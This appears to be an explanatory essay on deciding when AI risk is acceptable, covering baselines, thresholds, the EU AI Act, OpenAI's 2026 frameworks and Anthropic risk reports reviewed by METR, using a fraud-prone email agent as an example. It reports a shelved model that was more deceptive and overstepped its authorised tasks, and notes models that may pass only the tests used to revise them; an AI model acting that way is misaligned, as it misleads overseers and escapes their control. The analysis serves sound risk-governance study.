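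Comparing the AI with an existing system avoids having to decide how much risk is acceptable in absolute terms. The wholesaler could check whether the agent causes more harm than the staff who used to answer the mail, since people also fall for fraud. The comparison needs to cover total harm as well as the rate per message, because an agent that handles ten times as much mail can do more damage at a lower rate. If developers compare each version only with the last, and each update is 10% more dangerous but the difference is too small to detect, ten updates could make the system 2.6 times as dangerous. Comparing every version with the original baseline prevents this.

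A third approach is to set a threshold in advance and specify what must happen if a model crosses it. Under its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, OpenAI may not deploy a model with a "High" level of a dangerous capability until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. A "Critical" level requires safeguards during development as well. Such rules make it harder to change the criteria once a product is finished. Murray and colleagues object that the thresholds are based on capability instead of risk, so nobody can tell how much a safeguard has reduced the risk or whether the reduction is enough.

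Whoever sets a threshold also has to specify whether it applies to the best estimate or the cautious one. If the limit is 10 successful attacks a year, the wholesaler's agent passes on the best estimate of 4 but fails on the cautious estimate of 11.

The choice is rarely just between releasing a system and withholding it. Suppose full release would save the wholesaler £120,000 a year in staff time. A restricted version, in which staff approve anything that involves payments, attachments or accounts, would save £70,000 and cut the expected harm to a tenth:

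| Option | Net benefit if safeguards fail independently | Net benefit if they share causes |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold | £0 | £0 |
| Restricted release | £65,700 | £27,000 |
| Full release | £77,000 | −£310,000 |

Full release is disastrous if the safeguards share causes of failure, and only slightly better than the restricted version if they don't. On average, the restricted version is better if the chance of shared causes is above about 3%. The wholesaler can therefore decide without resolving the uncertainty, and can collect evidence about the check while the restricted version is in use.

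### What European law requires

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses credit. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and consider monitoring data collected after release. It must first remove or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then control those it cannot remove, and finally give users information and, where appropriate, training. It must test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds it has set in advance.

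The provider must also judge the residual risk acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system overall. Article 9 sets no numerical threshold, so the provider chooses a standard, which regulators can question.

These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amending regulation that took effect on July 27, 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI inside products that have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery, the date is now August 2, 2028. The wholesaler's email agent probably falls outside Article 9, since answering customers' mail is not one of the listed uses.

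Separate duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, lets developers show that they comply. Under its safety and security chapter, developers of the most capable models define levels of risk in advance, explain how they will decide whether a risk is acceptable, and allow a safety margin for uncertainty. They agree not to go ahead with a model whose risks they find unacceptable. The margin allows for gaps like the one between 4 and 11 in the wholesaler's case, but each developer proposes its own.

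OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses one process for both the EU's "systemic" risks and the "catastrophic" risks in California's law. It covers released models and, for risks that involve getting around human oversight, some models that OpenAI uses only internally.

### OpenAI's decisions in 2026

OpenAI changed its rules during the year as its models outgrew them. It began rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August, during its two-week pause in training, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). On September 1 it announced that Astra was the first model to meet the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which meant it needed stronger safeguards.

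On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward). Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, day-to-day operation and how to investigate incidents in which a model misbehaves. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unprecedented complexity.

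That is a fair description of the difficulty, but it also weakens the safeguard. If a safety case can't yet be rigorous, a company may approve a run based on an argument with known gaps. The proposal will be most useful if OpenAI states what would count as a failed case and stops the run when a case fails.

On the same day, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters) reported that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

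Shelving a nearly finished product is costly, so the decision is good evidence that the tests can change what OpenAI does. It is weaker evidence about the model released instead, because a developer that keeps revising a model until it passes the same tests may end up with one that does well only on those tests. To judge the released model, outsiders would need to know what changed between the two versions and whether the later one also passed tests that were not used to revise it.

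### Anthropic's risk report and METR's reviews

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues for a stated level of risk, and METR has reviewed several of them. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about *automated R&D*, the danger that AI speeds up the development of more powerful AI so much that safety work cannot keep up. This was partly because the report's survey evidence was weak. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

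*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the next report, notes that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic kept its estimate for automated R&D at "low", but with less confidence, because its best task-based tests had become too easy for its models. It also disclosed that a gap in a classifier that filters for chemical and biological misuse had gone unnoticed for eleven months, so any risk calculation made in that time would have relied on a safeguard that was partly missing.

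The August report said that AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) adds that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code going into the company's products, but that Anthropic did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast.

A factor of two matters because of a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities that is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause.

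*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the report. METR had access to the private version and found that the public one had understated the acceleration. The public version said "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but Anthropic also wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

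The public sentence accurately reported the central estimate but left out uncertainty that affected the decision. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on November 5, 2026, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

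METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimated that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3, which is too wide to show whether progress has passed a threshold of two. If the threshold is meant as an early warning, it is sensible to act once the upper part of the range passes it, because waiting until the lower end does would make the warning late. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, judged that Anthropic had already passed the threshold. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

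Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers speed up. METR could state its main conclusions and disclose which important findings depended on redacted material. These terms were better than those of an earlier review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could also have vetoed its publication, and readers might then never have known that the review existed. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

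### Who accepts the risk and who bears it

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. All of them belong to the company that profits from a release. At the wholesaler, a director would decide, probably on the advice of whoever proposed the agent.

Much of the harm falls on people other than the wholesaler. When the agent sends a customer a thief's bank details, the customer may lose the money. Suppose a further check would cost the wholesaler £8,000 a year and prevent nearly all of the £12,000 expected harm from this fraud. The check is worth buying if everyone's losses count, but if the customers bear the losses, the wholesaler saves nothing by buying it and may decide to accept a risk that falls on its customers.

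The wholesaler's incentive would be corrected if it had to pay for such losses, or if a regulator required it to count them under ALARP. If customers were told that an AI agent handles their invoices, they could at least confirm bank details by telephone. Outside reviewers can expose a weak argument, as METR did, but METR could not stop Anthropic from using or releasing a model.

None of these remedies works well for a catastrophe. A developer could not compensate the victims, most of whom might never have used the developer's products or had a chance to refuse the risk. Bloomfield and Rushby do not consider resilience directly applicable to systems whose failure would be irreversible. For these systems, they would use resilience methods earlier, to detect near-misses and warning signs while people can still impose effective controls.
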